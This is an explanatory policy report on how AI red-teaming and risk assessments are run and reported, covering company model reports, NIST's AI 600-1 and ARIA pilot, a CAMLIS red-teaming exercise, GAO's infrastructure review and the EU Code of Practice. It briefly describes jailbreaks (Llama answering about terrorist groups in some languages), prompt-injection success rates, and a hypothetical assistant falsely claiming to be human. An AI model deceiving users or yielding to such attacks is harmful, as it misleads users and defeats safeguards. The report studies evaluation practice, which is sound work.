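In their summary of the public record, Feffer and colleagues report no instructions to the experts, no definition of success set in advance, no level of risk that Anthropic would have found unacceptable and no full cost. They also don't say whether this team had a model without guardrails. Anthropic kept the harmful outputs private and was piloting a process for sharing vulnerabilities with appropriate outsiders, but Feffer and colleagues assumed that it had not yet shared them.

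Without these answers, readers know that experts found something worrying but can't tell how worrying it was. They also can't tell whether the findings concern Claude 2's underlying abilities or its guardrails, and another team couldn't repeat the work. Keeping the outputs secret is easy to defend, but Anthropic could have disclosed the type of access and the success criteria without helping anyone build a weapon.

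### Have company reports become more uniform?

Nobody appears to have repeated the six-case comparison on newer models, so the evidence on trends comes from studies done for other purposes. Together, they suggest that the leading companies now report much more than they did in 2023, but that what they report differs from company to company.

Benchmarks should be the easiest tests to report uniformly. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on three models from spring 2025 against STREAM, a reporting standard published later that year. STREAM covers chemical and biological benchmarks but not red-teaming. All three reports failed to meet the same seven of the 23 criteria, and all three lacked a full account of elicitation.

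One of their examples shows how much a small reporting choice can matter. OpenAI used a version of a virology test with one correct answer per question, on which its o3 and older o1 models both scored 59 per cent, suggesting no improvement. When the test's makers required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35.

Reports on red-teaming leave even more room for such choices. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compared what four companies had published by mid-2026 on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document for an AI agent to read. Anthropic reported that 31.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded without safeguards, and 0.5 per cent with them. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 (higher is better) for known attacks through its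 connections to other services. Google published no figure. Meta reported that its separate guardrail software reduced the success rate of attacks on a public benchmark from 17.6 to 1.75 per cent.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores can't be meaningfully compared, because Anthropic's attackers adapted to the model's responses, whereas OpenAI's attacks were already known. A buyer might still subtract OpenAI's score from one, get 3.7 per cent, and conclude that GPT-5.5 was more than eight times safer than the unprotected Claude. That comparison would also penalise Anthropic for publishing the harder test.

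The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, compares nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July 2026 tables include several details of the kind missing for Claude 2. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported using nine biology experts and two chemistry experts, and it scored their findings with written rubrics. It also tested variants without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the same version they had last tested for chemical and biological risks, while Google described the changes it made after its final tests.

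Google's reporting on these risks seems to have improved. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Google for mentioning open-ended red-teaming of Gemini 2.5 Pro but sharing only the results of six multiple-choice tests. The institute's 2026 table describes red-teaming scenarios that experts designed for each stage of an attack, with information from the web as a baseline.

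The gap between companies remains wide. For the same category of risk, the institute found no mention of evaluations for the latest models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. Progress can stall. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI and Z.ai with sharing more about their risk assessments. Seven months later its reviewers gave Z.ai an F for risk assessment and xAI a D-minus, and the 2026 tables give no details of Z.ai's chemical and biological evaluations.

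Reports on outside testers vary in similar ways. In a table from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute lists nine external testers for OpenAI's GPT-5, whose longest continuous access was between two and three weeks. Google allowed up to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not name its testers, and Meta mentioned none for Llama 4. Some of this information came from companies' answers to the institute's survey, so someone reading only their published reports would learn less.

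The meaning of "red-teaming" isn't settled either. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes an independent study with nearly 800 participants as a "rigorous red-teaming exercise". It was an uplift study, which measures how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task. Amazon strengthened its safeguards after the study found an improvement in planning radiological attacks. Most red-teaming reports lack such valuable evidence. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that they rarely measure what people could have done with ordinary tools such as a search engine, and that many campaigns yield only terse summaries.

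Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) go further in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, saying that companies almost never publish the protocol behind a red-team summary or the reasons for its risk threshold. This claim is closer to an informed judgement than a survey finding, because it comes from a position paper arguing for stricter rules at a major AI conference. The rubrics and expert numbers in Anthropic's report suggest that "almost never" is now a little too strong for the leading companies, at least on parts of the protocol.

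SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks before models are released, has published its own report on GPT-5.5. It says it follows AEF-1, a common standard for independent evaluators, in every assessment. If several testers follow the same standard, the companies that hire them may produce more similar reports without having agreed on a format.

Legislators are pushing for disclosure too. The Future of Life Institute cites provisions in California, New York and Illinois that require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. As the institute summarises them, these provisions don't specify a test method, so a company could apparently comply with a few paragraphs that leave out the testers' instructions and the criteria for success.

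## NIST's red-teaming exercises and what they showed about its risk list

Red-team reports are hard to compare when companies sort their findings differently. A common list of risks could help, and NIST published one in July 2024. That October, a group of testers used part of the list to test commercial AI products and judged how useful it was.

### The twelve risks in AI 600-1

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called AI 600-1, adapts the institute's general advice on AI risk to generative AI, which produces content such as text, images, audio or video. Biden's executive order asked for it, but it is voluntary. It describes twelve risks for which NIST saw existing evidence and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

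| Risk category | What it covers, in brief |
|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Threats, incitement, hate, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data Privacy | Leaks or unauthorised use of personal and sensitive data |
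| Environmental Impacts | Damage to ecosystems from heavy use of computing power |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups, and outputs that are too alike |
| Human-AI Configuration | People treating a system as human, trusting it too much or too little, or becoming emotionally entangled with it |
| Information Integrity | Content that blurs fact with opinion or fiction, including disinformation |
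| Information Security | Help with cyberattacks, and attacks on the AI system itself |
| Intellectual Property | Unauthorised copying of protected work, and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults without their consent |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | Untraceable or poorly vetted data, models and software from suppliers |

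A red-teamer can test most of these by typing prompts, though prompts reveal little about electricity use or where a supplier got its data.

The categories overlap because NIST named some risks after an outcome, some after the thing at risk and some after the source of the problem. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, that is a confabulation and arguably also a privacy harm. In a footnote, NIST suggests grouping the risks into technical faults, misuse and effects on society, and puts data privacy in all three groups.

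NIST then suggests more than 200 actions, several of which concern red-teaming. These include red-teaming for attacks such as prompt injection and training-data poisoning, and for leaks of personal or confidential information. To look for bias, red-teamers can change one detail of a prompt, such as a person's sex, or use a prompt with little context, such as "leader". NIST also suggests that organisations check that red-teamers are not directly involved in developing the model they test, and that organisations document the instructions they give to red-teamers. An appendix describes four kinds of team: members of the public, experts, a mixture of the two, and people and AI working together.

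Of the five levels on the scale, AI 600-1 provides a definition and parts of a procedure. It has no minimum number of testers or hours, no common measure and no pass mark. Organisations set their own thresholds for releasing a system.

NIST tagged each action with the risks it addresses, but the tags are an unreliable index. The action on red-teaming for privacy leaks is tagged Human-AI Configuration, Information Integrity and Intellectual Property, but not Data Privacy. A company that searched the tables for "Data Privacy" would find advice on who should conduct red-teaming but miss the suggestion to red-team for leaks.

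### The exercise at CAMLIS

In August 2024, Axios reported in *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* that NIST and Humane Intelligence, an AI ethics nonprofit, were starting a competition to find flaws in AI office software. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), a short conference paper by the organisers, reports that 457 people enrolled in an online qualifying round open to any adult living in the United States. The organisers chose the final team from the 30 highest scorers.

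The final took place in Arlington, Virginia, during CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security held on 24–26 October. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a WIRED story from August 2025, reports that about 40 researchers took part in the two-day exercise. It lists the targets as Meta's Llama language model, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's generator of video avatars, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. The owners had applied to have their systems tested, and company representatives attended.

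Kennedy and colleagues explain that the organisers divided the red-teamers into two teams and gave them six risk categories. The teams tried to make each system produce the kinds of output or behaviour the categories describe. They also assessed how well the categories worked as a framework for red-teaming. The exercise therefore tested NIST's guidance as well as the products, which none of the six company exercises had set out to do.

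The teams found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder. Llama would share information about joining terrorist groups if a tester asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Testers got other systems to disclose personal data or give guidance on cyberattacks.

These are real weaknesses, but the total of 139 is hard to interpret. The published accounts don't give the number of attempts, the split between the four systems or the rule for deciding when two methods were different. The Llama finding could count as one method, asking in a language where the guardrails are weaker, or as four. The testers were also far from typical users. They had qualified by producing many failures in the online round, and one of them recalls in *Red Teaming 2*, a blog post, that they "worked collaboratively" on the systems. We can therefore learn little from the total about ordinary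 use, or about which of the four very different products was safest.

### One reply, two categories

The testers reportedly found some of NIST's categories too vague to be useful in practice, but neither The Decoder nor the organisers' paper names those categories. The finding calls for some caution because the organisers already had a view on the matter. Kennedy and colleagues list the complaint that common risk lists are "too general to be readily operationalizable" among the criticisms their exercise tried to address. Still, NIST's own definitions make the finding easy to believe.

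Human-AI Configuration is a good example. It is probably one of the six categories, since The Decoder mentions unhealthy emotional bonds among the misuses the teams looked for. Suppose a red-teamer tells an AI office assistant about a bad day and asks whether it is a real person. The assistant replies that it is Sam from the support desk and always looks forward to their chats.

A tester could correctly file a model's false claim to be human under Confabulation, because NIST gives such a claim as an example in its section on that risk. Another tester could correctly file it under Human-AI Configuration, which covers interactions that can lead someone to treat a system as human or become emotionally entangled with it. If two teams each collected twenty such claims, one could report twenty cases of Confabulation and none of Human-AI Configuration, and the other could report the reverse.

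The choice of risk category also affects the fix. The actions tagged for Confabulation include verifying the sources and citations in a system's answers, which would do nothing about Sam. Those under Human-AI Configuration include tracking human images and mentions of feelings in the interface, which is much more relevant to the problem.

Suppose the assistant never claims to be human and only writes that it looks forward to chatting with the user. One tester finds this polite and records no failure, while the other records a failure because a lonely employee who reads it every day might grow attached. The testers can't resolve this using NIST's definition, because it concerns what may happen to the user and they have only a transcript of what the system wrote. A usable rule would have to describe the output, for example by counting any claim to be human or any expression of affection as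 a failure.

In NIST's defence, it offered the categories as "a lens" for managing risk, not as a scoring scheme, and acknowledged that some cut across others. Testers could also file one output under several categories, which would resolve most of the disagreement about Sam but not the disagreement about the friendly remark.

Kennedy and colleagues favour fitting risk categories to local norms wherever people will use a system. In late 2024 Humane Intelligence also worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority on an exercise across nine countries and languages. Partner institutes in the exercise developed a method for judging harms in context. Local definitions may well help two teams in the same country to agree, but they could make it harder to compare scores between countries, because the same answer might be a failure in one and acceptable in another.

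### Why the report stayed unpublished

The participants wrote a report on the vulnerabilities and their methods, but it never came out. In another blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), one participant noted that this was in January 2025 and invited readers to "draw your own conclusions".

The reasons reported so far come mostly from anonymous sources. According to The Decoder, several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the aim was to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden, and compared the situation to past political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. An anonymous participant suspected political resistance to topics related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The Decoder also mentions an unattributed theory that the government had shifted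 its focus to AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

The timing fits the first explanation but doesn't prove it, and more than one of these reasons could be true. Whatever the reason, NIST's readers didn't get the testers' detailed assessment of its categories. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI action plan called for similar red-teaming and for changes to NIST's framework, including the removal of terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change". Removing those terms would not make the remaining categories easier to apply.

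### Three ways of testing the same application

The online qualifying round also served as the red-teaming part of a NIST pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). For this pilot, NIST wrote narrow rules for three everyday tasks instead of using broad categories. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to NIST's abstract of the pilot report.

Each task was a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. Meal Planner had to respect a user's dietary needs, a proxy for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. Pathfinder had to give factual travel advice, a proxy for the risk that a model confidently states falsehoods. The stand-ins let members of the public test safely, but using them assumes that they predict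 the serious cases. That may not hold, because developers train models hard to withhold bomb-making instructions and have much less reason to train them to withhold the plot of a TV series.

NIST (2025), also called AI 700-2, describes the pilot. An application could violate its guardrail by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content. This rule is sensible because an application that refused every question would otherwise get a perfect score.

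NIST then tested the applications at three levels:

- Model testing used fixed prompts. In TV Spoilers, the script said that the user wanted no spoilers for *Friends* beyond a certain episode in season 4, and later asked about Chandler's love interests.
- Red-teaming used people who were trying to break the guardrails. In Pathfinder, they might try to get directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu.
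- Field testing used people with ordinary aims, such as planning a meal or a trip, who could continue the conversation until they had what they needed.

Mark Przybocki of NIST said in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal effects nobody knew about in advance. NIST supplied the testers, scripts and guardrail criteria for the programme, according to its *ARIA Program Companion Document*, so a company couldn't choose gentler testers.

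### How people judged the conversations

Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations, recording whether a risk was present and whether the application had violated its guardrail. Some also rated how useful the answers were or how confident they sounded. NIST's *ARIA Annotation* describes the training, feedback, calibration and quality checks meant to make their judgements repeatable.

The human testers filled in questionnaires. Red-teamers had to report how many attacks they had tried and how many had succeeded, information missing from the total of 139 at CAMLIS. The questionnaire also asked whether it was obvious when an attack had worked.

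Judging was difficult even with a narrow rule. Before calibration, the annotators recorded 185 violations and 445 cases without one, and couldn't decide in another 111, about 15 per cent of the 741 judgements on the question. The calibrated results contain 49 violations, 218 cases without one and none undecided. Calibration may have removed the uncertainty, but NIST's totals don't show whether both sets cover the same conversations, so they don't establish that calibration caused the drop in the share of violations.

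### How far the three levels agreed

NIST combined the judgements into the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. *Branching Out* (2025) describes its structure as a "measurement tree", in which answers to single questions feed into broader scores. The tree for each application ends in one score for validity and reliability, which is roughly how well the application served its purpose. Scores run up to 10, and a higher score means more risk.

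| Score | Pathfinder (Application A) | TV Spoilers (Application B) | Meal Planner (Application C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field use | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each application scored highest at a different level of testing. Red-teaming produced the highest score for Pathfinder, ordinary use for TV Spoilers, and fixed prompts for Meal Planner. In each case the overall score equals the highest of the three, so it can depend heavily on which levels are used. A company that had only red-teamed Meal Planner would have reported 3.39 instead of 6.30.

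Part of the disagreement comes from who did the judging. The scores for red-teaming and field use combine the annotators' judgements with the testers' own impressions, while the scores for fixed prompts come from annotators alone. If only the annotators' scores count, red-teaming and field use are much closer, with red-teaming scoring between 3.5 and 3.8 across the three applications and field use between 3.0 and 3.6. Fixed prompts remain the outlier, with a low score for Pathfinder and a high one for Meal Planner. This is probably because NIST used only five scripted prompts for Pathfinder, three for TV Spoilers and eight for Meal Planner. With so few, one awkward prompt, such as the Meal Planner request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", could change the score considerably.

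The TV application's riskiest level depends on how the users' scores are combined. Its field score of 4.29 is the average of 3.58 from the annotators and 5.00 from the users. The 5.00 matches the median of five questionnaire scores (5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0.00). Using their mean, 3.33, would have lowered the field score to about 3.46 and made red-teaming the riskiest level.

The 0.00 was the users' score for whether the application had revealed spoilers, which was the failure the task was about. The three scores of 5.00 were for how helpful, complete and satisfying the information was. Much of the "risk" in ordinary use therefore came from people finding the application mediocre. That matters to whether a product works as intended, but a reader who saw only the 4.29 could easily think the application had leaked forbidden information.

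### What NIST concluded about its measures

NIST concluded from the pilot that all three kinds of testing can contribute to one measure, and that the approach "holds great promise". It was more reserved about the scores, and warned readers not to compare the three applications, because each score in the published examples belongs to a different application doing a different task. *Branching Out* explains that the scores were presented this way to prevent people from ranking models on pilot results that did not yet account for measurement uncertainty. Without an estimate of that uncertainty, nobody can tell whether the gap between 2.88 and 2.36 reflects anything about Pathfinder or only which testers took part.

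NIST plans to calculate that uncertainty, consider giving some questions more weight than others, and improve how it combines different kinds of data. While designing the test, it also intends to match its questions to the quality it wants to measure. In the pilot, it did this after testing had finished, which may help explain how lukewarm reviews came to be counted in a risk score.

NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for oversight, reporting or certification, so a regulator could not use it as a pass mark. In September 2026 NIST published an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

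## AI risk assessments for US critical infrastructure

The 2023 executive order also required federal agencies to assess the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking, which is a broader task than red-teaming. According to the law firm Brownstein, the first assessments were due within 90 days and new ones every year after that.

The order specified the subject and deadline of the assessments but not the method. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which collected the assessments, supplied a template. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then checked every assessment against the same list of activities. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-25-107435), published in December 2024, is therefore a rare chance to see what many teams do with the same government template.

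### Seventeen assessments

US policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with at least one lead agency. For example, the Department of Energy leads on energy, the Environmental Protection Agency on water and the Treasury on finance. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates the work across sectors. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes this work as voluntary partnerships between government and business. In January 2024, nine departments and agencies submitted 17 AI risk assessments, one for each sector and one for elections.

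For their AI risk assessments, the agencies reviewed published work and consulted industry. Of 18 industry councils, 17 told GAO that the agencies had asked for their views on AI risks. Unlike a red team, the agencies didn't have to attack any systems.

CISA sent out its template in December 2023. It had sections for the assessment's method, the uses of AI in the sector, the risks, and strategies to mitigate them. CISA also provided three risk categories: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install AI.

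### What GAO expected and what it found

GAO drew six activities from federal policy and guidance, including NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment. It rated an activity as fully addressed if the assessment covered every element, and as partly addressed if it covered at least one. The figures below are counts of assessments rather than agencies, because CISA led nine of the 17.

| Activity | Fully addressed | Partly addressed | Not addressed |
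|---|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify mitigation strategies | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match mitigation strategies to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

To identify a risk fully, an agency had to document the threat, the vulnerability it could exploit, the likelihood, and the impact (the size of the harm). Most of the 17 assessments included the threat, the vulnerability and the impact, but only one included likelihood. None included a measure of the level of risk, which requires both likelihood and impact.

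These ratings show whether each element was present, not its quality, so an assessment with a thin list of mitigation strategies could apparently get the same rating as one with a careful list. GAO's method also left room for judgement. Most assessments gave the impact, one of the two components of the level of risk, so a more generous auditor might have rated some of them as partly addressing that activity. The agencies submitted their assessments before GAO began its audit in February 2024, so they had never seen the six activities as a set of instructions. The results are therefore a fairer criticism of DHS's guidance than of the agencies that followed it.

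GAO didn't say which sectors had which gaps, because the assessments might contain sensitive information. But it published totals for each sector, and some of the gaps can be worked out from these. The assessment of government facilities fully addressed two activities and failed to address the other four. Only one combination of activities fits both these totals and the table above, so this must be the assessment that identified neither risks nor mitigation strategies.

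### A power grid with and without a likelihood

Suppose a grid operator uses an AI tool to forecast the next day's electricity demand and decide which power stations to run. An attacker could feed it false weather data (the threat), because the tool accepts an outside supplier's data without checking it (the vulnerability). If the attack succeeded on a cold evening, 200,000 homes would lose power for six hours (the impact). The figures in this example are invented.

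Most of the 17 assessments included these three elements but did not estimate likelihood. An official who read such an assessment would know that the false weather data could cause the loss of 1.2 million home-hours of electricity, but not whether to deal with it before other risks. Suppose a second AI tool, which schedules maintenance, might overlook a worn part and leave 5,000 homes without power for ten hours. That is 50,000 home-hours, so the false weather data looks 24 times worse on harm alone.

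Adding a likelihood reverses the order.

| Risk | Harm if it happens | Chance in one year | Average harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| False weather data | 1,200,000 home-hours | 0.5 per cent | 6,000 home-hours |
| Overlooked worn part | 50,000 home-hours | 40 per cent | 20,000 home-hours |

The official might still decide to guard against the bigger blackout first, since one very long outage can do more damage than many short ones, but would now be choosing deliberately. Without a likelihood, the official couldn't rank the false-data risk. At a likelihood of 0.5 per cent, it ranks below the worn part, but at 5 per cent its average harm would be 60,000 home-hours a year, three times that of the worn part.

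A rough estimate is enough to rank the two risks by average harm. The false-data attack ranks first only if the chance of a successful one is above about 1.7 per cent a year, so an engineer who could only put that chance between 0.1 and 1 per cent could still rank the attack second.

Likelihood has to mean the same thing in every assessment. GAO defines it as the probability that a threat "is capable of exploiting a given vulnerability", with no period of time. One agency could therefore report the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, and another the chance of a successful attack in a given year. Both might write "30 per cent", but the figures would not be comparable. A template that asked for likelihood without specifying which meaning to use would fill a gap in the assessments, but nobody could rank them across sectors.

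DHS drew on CISA's analysis of the assessments for the safety guidelines it published for infrastructure owners in April 2024. The agencies had identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, and they reported that their sectors had mostly adopted it for work that was already partly automated. DHS could find these patterns without knowing how likely each risk was, but it would have needed that information to decide whether to address a risk to the grid before a risk to the water supply.

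### From the template to the assessments

Most of the agencies told GAO that they had followed DHS's guidance and template, which did not cover likelihood, evaluating the level of risk, or matching mitigation strategies to risks. No assessment fully addressed any of the three activities that depended on these missing items, while at least 15 fully addressed each of the other three. GAO called the incomplete guidance a key contributing factor to these gaps.

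GAO also said that agencies failed to match strategies to risks partly because they hadn't evaluated the level of risk. This explanation is less convincing. The grid operator doesn't need to know how likely an attack is to see that a second source of weather data would protect against false data. Likelihood matters more for deciding which protection to buy first. Some of the failures GAO describes were also more basic. One assessment mentioned multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable but didn't state what they were. Another listed strategies against attacks that use AI but didn't link them to the specific risks.

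Judging by the sector totals, the template made the assessments quite uniform. Fourteen of the 17 fully addressed the same three activities: documenting the method, identifying uses and identifying mitigation strategies. Results varied more where the template had no section. Of the nine assessments led by CISA, which wrote the template, four partly matched mitigation strategies to risks and five didn't attempt it.

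A better template might not have produced likelihood estimates. Likelihood is probably the hardest item on GAO's list to estimate, so agencies might have left a section for it blank. But one assessment included it without any prompt from the template, so it was possible to do.

### The agencies' explanations

The agencies said that 90 days was too short to do the work comfortably. They had the template for even less time, at most about two months, because it arrived in December and the deadline was 29 January. The lack of time is a reasonable excuse for a rough assessment, but a weaker one for leaving out likelihood altogether, since a rough range would have been better than nothing.

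Most agencies also said that uses of AI were changing quickly and that they had little data on uses or risks in their sectors. CISA officials added that historical data was limited and might remain so. They had therefore concentrated on identifying uses of AI and the risks relevant to each.

The lack of data is the better explanation. Engineers have long records of storms and equipment failures, but in 2023 there was no comparable record of attacks on AI forecasting tools. An agency could have asked experts for a range instead, but the experts might have disagreed widely. Likelihoods from two sectors could then reflect the choice of experts as much as the risks. A template could limit this problem by having agencies state who made each estimate and on what evidence.

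There is now more evidence of attackers using AI. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a February 2026 case in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack, reportedly getting into devices with weak passwords. In another case, from June, attackers used AI agents to test malicious code against security products. These cases make the threat more credible, but to estimate how often such attacks succeed, an agency would also need to know how many failed and how many systems were exposed.

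### The recommendation and what happened to it

GAO's one recommendation was that DHS quickly update its guidance and template to close the gaps, including those on identifying risks and evaluating their level, and share the updates with all the lead agencies.

CISA improved the template in August 2024, before GAO published its review. The new version covered matching mitigation strategies to specific uses of AI and included quantitative elements such as percentages or rankings, but GAO found that it didn't fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. An agency could presumably have ranked its risks by size of harm alone, which would have put the false weather data first in the grid example. A separate DHS framework from November 2024 covered impact but not likelihood.

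DHS agreed with the recommendation in a letter dated 2 December 2024. It promised further guidance that would add "consequence and likelihood scoring", with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2025. That was two months too late for the second round of assessments, which was due by the end of January. However, DHS said it had already reviewed the new approach at a workshop and would keep discussing it with the agencies before they submitted their assessments.

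Trump revoked the 2023 order days before the second round of assessments was due, and GAO's latest status note doesn't mention any assessments from that round. A second round under the revised template would have been a good test of GAO's explanation. If agencies had started matching strategies to risks but still left out likelihood, the template would have looked like the main cause.

A second obstacle followed in March, when the White House issued *Executive Order 14239* (2025), which states that preparedness is best managed at "State, local, and even individual levels". According to *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts in Federal Role*, the order started a comprehensive review of federal policies on preparedness and infrastructure. One of those policies is NSM-22, a national security memorandum from April 2024. CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical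 Infrastructure Security and Resilience* says the agency had written guidance on sector risk assessments to help the lead agencies meet the memorandum's requirements.

DHS has told GAO that work under the memorandum is on hold and that nobody can develop sector-specific risk assessments until the review is finished. GAO therefore still lists the recommendation as open. As of July 2026, the estimated completion date was 31 March 2027, two years after the original date.

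Long delays are not unusual for GAO recommendations, and DHS's record is better than average. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the Secretary of Homeland Security, gives the department's implementation rate as 86 per cent, compared with 77 per cent across the government for recommendations made five years earlier. DHS had 507 open recommendations in July 2026. The letter doesn't mention the AI assessments, but it describes a similar problem with guidance for the same lead agencies. CISA had not told them how to work with other agencies on cyber risks to operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment such as power station machinery.

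## Adversarial testing in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act makes adversarial testing a legal duty, and the regulator can fine companies that neglect it, whereas most of the US federal measures described so far were voluntary or have lapsed. The Act uses "adversarial testing" to mean testing with inputs meant to make a model fail, which includes red-teaming. It covers the subject in a single clause, and most of the detail comes from a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted with hundreds of participants from industry, universities and civil society.

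### Who must test, and to which protocols

Article 55 of the Act requires some providers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of this evaluation, they must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

The duty applies to providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. A systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 US order. The code was drafted on the assumption that only a few companies would be covered.

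The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market. A company can't avoid it by offering a model only inside its own product. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that such a model usually still counts as on the market, and that an exemption for purely internal uses doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

As of December 2026, these models appear to have no harmonised standard, a technical document that companies can follow to show that they comply with a law. Providers therefore have to follow protocols that nobody has yet standardised for this purpose. The EU plans a harmonised standard, and datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*, a Swiss summary of the rules, gives August 2027 as the earliest expected date, two years after the duty began.

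The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help in the meantime. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments on systemic risk. Signatories may also rely on international standards, such as those from ISO, to the extent that these cover the same topics. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, and a company that doesn't sign must meet Article 55 in some other way. According to the chronology in *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing on 30 July 2025, while Meta refused.

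### One risk from identification to decision

Suppose Firm A, whose ten employees tested a chatbot for two days, signs the Code before releasing a powerful new model. Someone might use the model to help make a biological weapon.

Firm A can't leave this risk out, because the Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or senior decision-makers. Firm A must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, but it may conclude that there are none.

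Firm A then writes scenarios for how the harm could happen. One might involve a lone biology graduate with a few thousand euros, and another a well-funded group with trained microbiologists. The Code calls for scenarios that are "appropriate", including in number and level of detail, so Firm A could argue that the graduate scenario alone is enough.

Next, Firm A evaluates the model. The evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art" and include open-ended testing, which looks for behaviour that nobody predicted. Red-teaming appears only in a list of example methods, alongside benchmarks, question sets and human uplift studies. On this wording, Firm A could measure the model's biological knowledge without a red team. It would still have to use adversarial methods, because Article 55 requires them and another part of the Code requires testing guardrails under attack.

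Firm A uses the results for risk modelling, which means tracing how the model could lead to harm. For the biology graduate, the firm might list the stages of an attack and note where the model gave useful help and where the graduate would still have been stuck.

Firm A must then estimate both the probability and the severity of the harm. Most of the US infrastructure assessments left out likelihood, so this is an improvement, but the estimate can be a word instead of a number. One of the Code's examples is "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". Firm A might write "unlikely" for a chance of one in 50 per year and Firm B for a chance of one in 5,000, so the regulator would receive identical estimates for probabilities that differ a hundredfold.

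Firm A decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing it with tiers that it defined itself. For the four listed risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Firm A might set its critical tier at the point where novices using the model write plans that experts judge workable. Firm B might set its own where trained microbiologists using the model finish a planning task in half the usual time. Both could satisfy the Code, yet the same model might be acceptable under Firm A's tiers and unacceptable under Firm B's, or the reverse. Each firm must also include a safety margin, for instance in case its testers missed something, but the Code only requires the margin to be "appropriate".

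If the risk is unacceptable, Firm A can't proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. The Code therefore requires each company to meet a standard for acceptable risk that the company sets itself.

Firm A reports its work to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. This Model Report must arrive by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. Among other things, it includes:

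- the results of the evaluations, and how the company ran and scored them
- the elicitation methods, and the access and resources that the testers had
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out

This information covers much of the question bank that Feffer and colleagues proposed for red-teaming exercises. By comparing two such reports, the AI Office could often work out why the results differed. The public gets much less, because signatories publish only a summary without sensitive details, and only if publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

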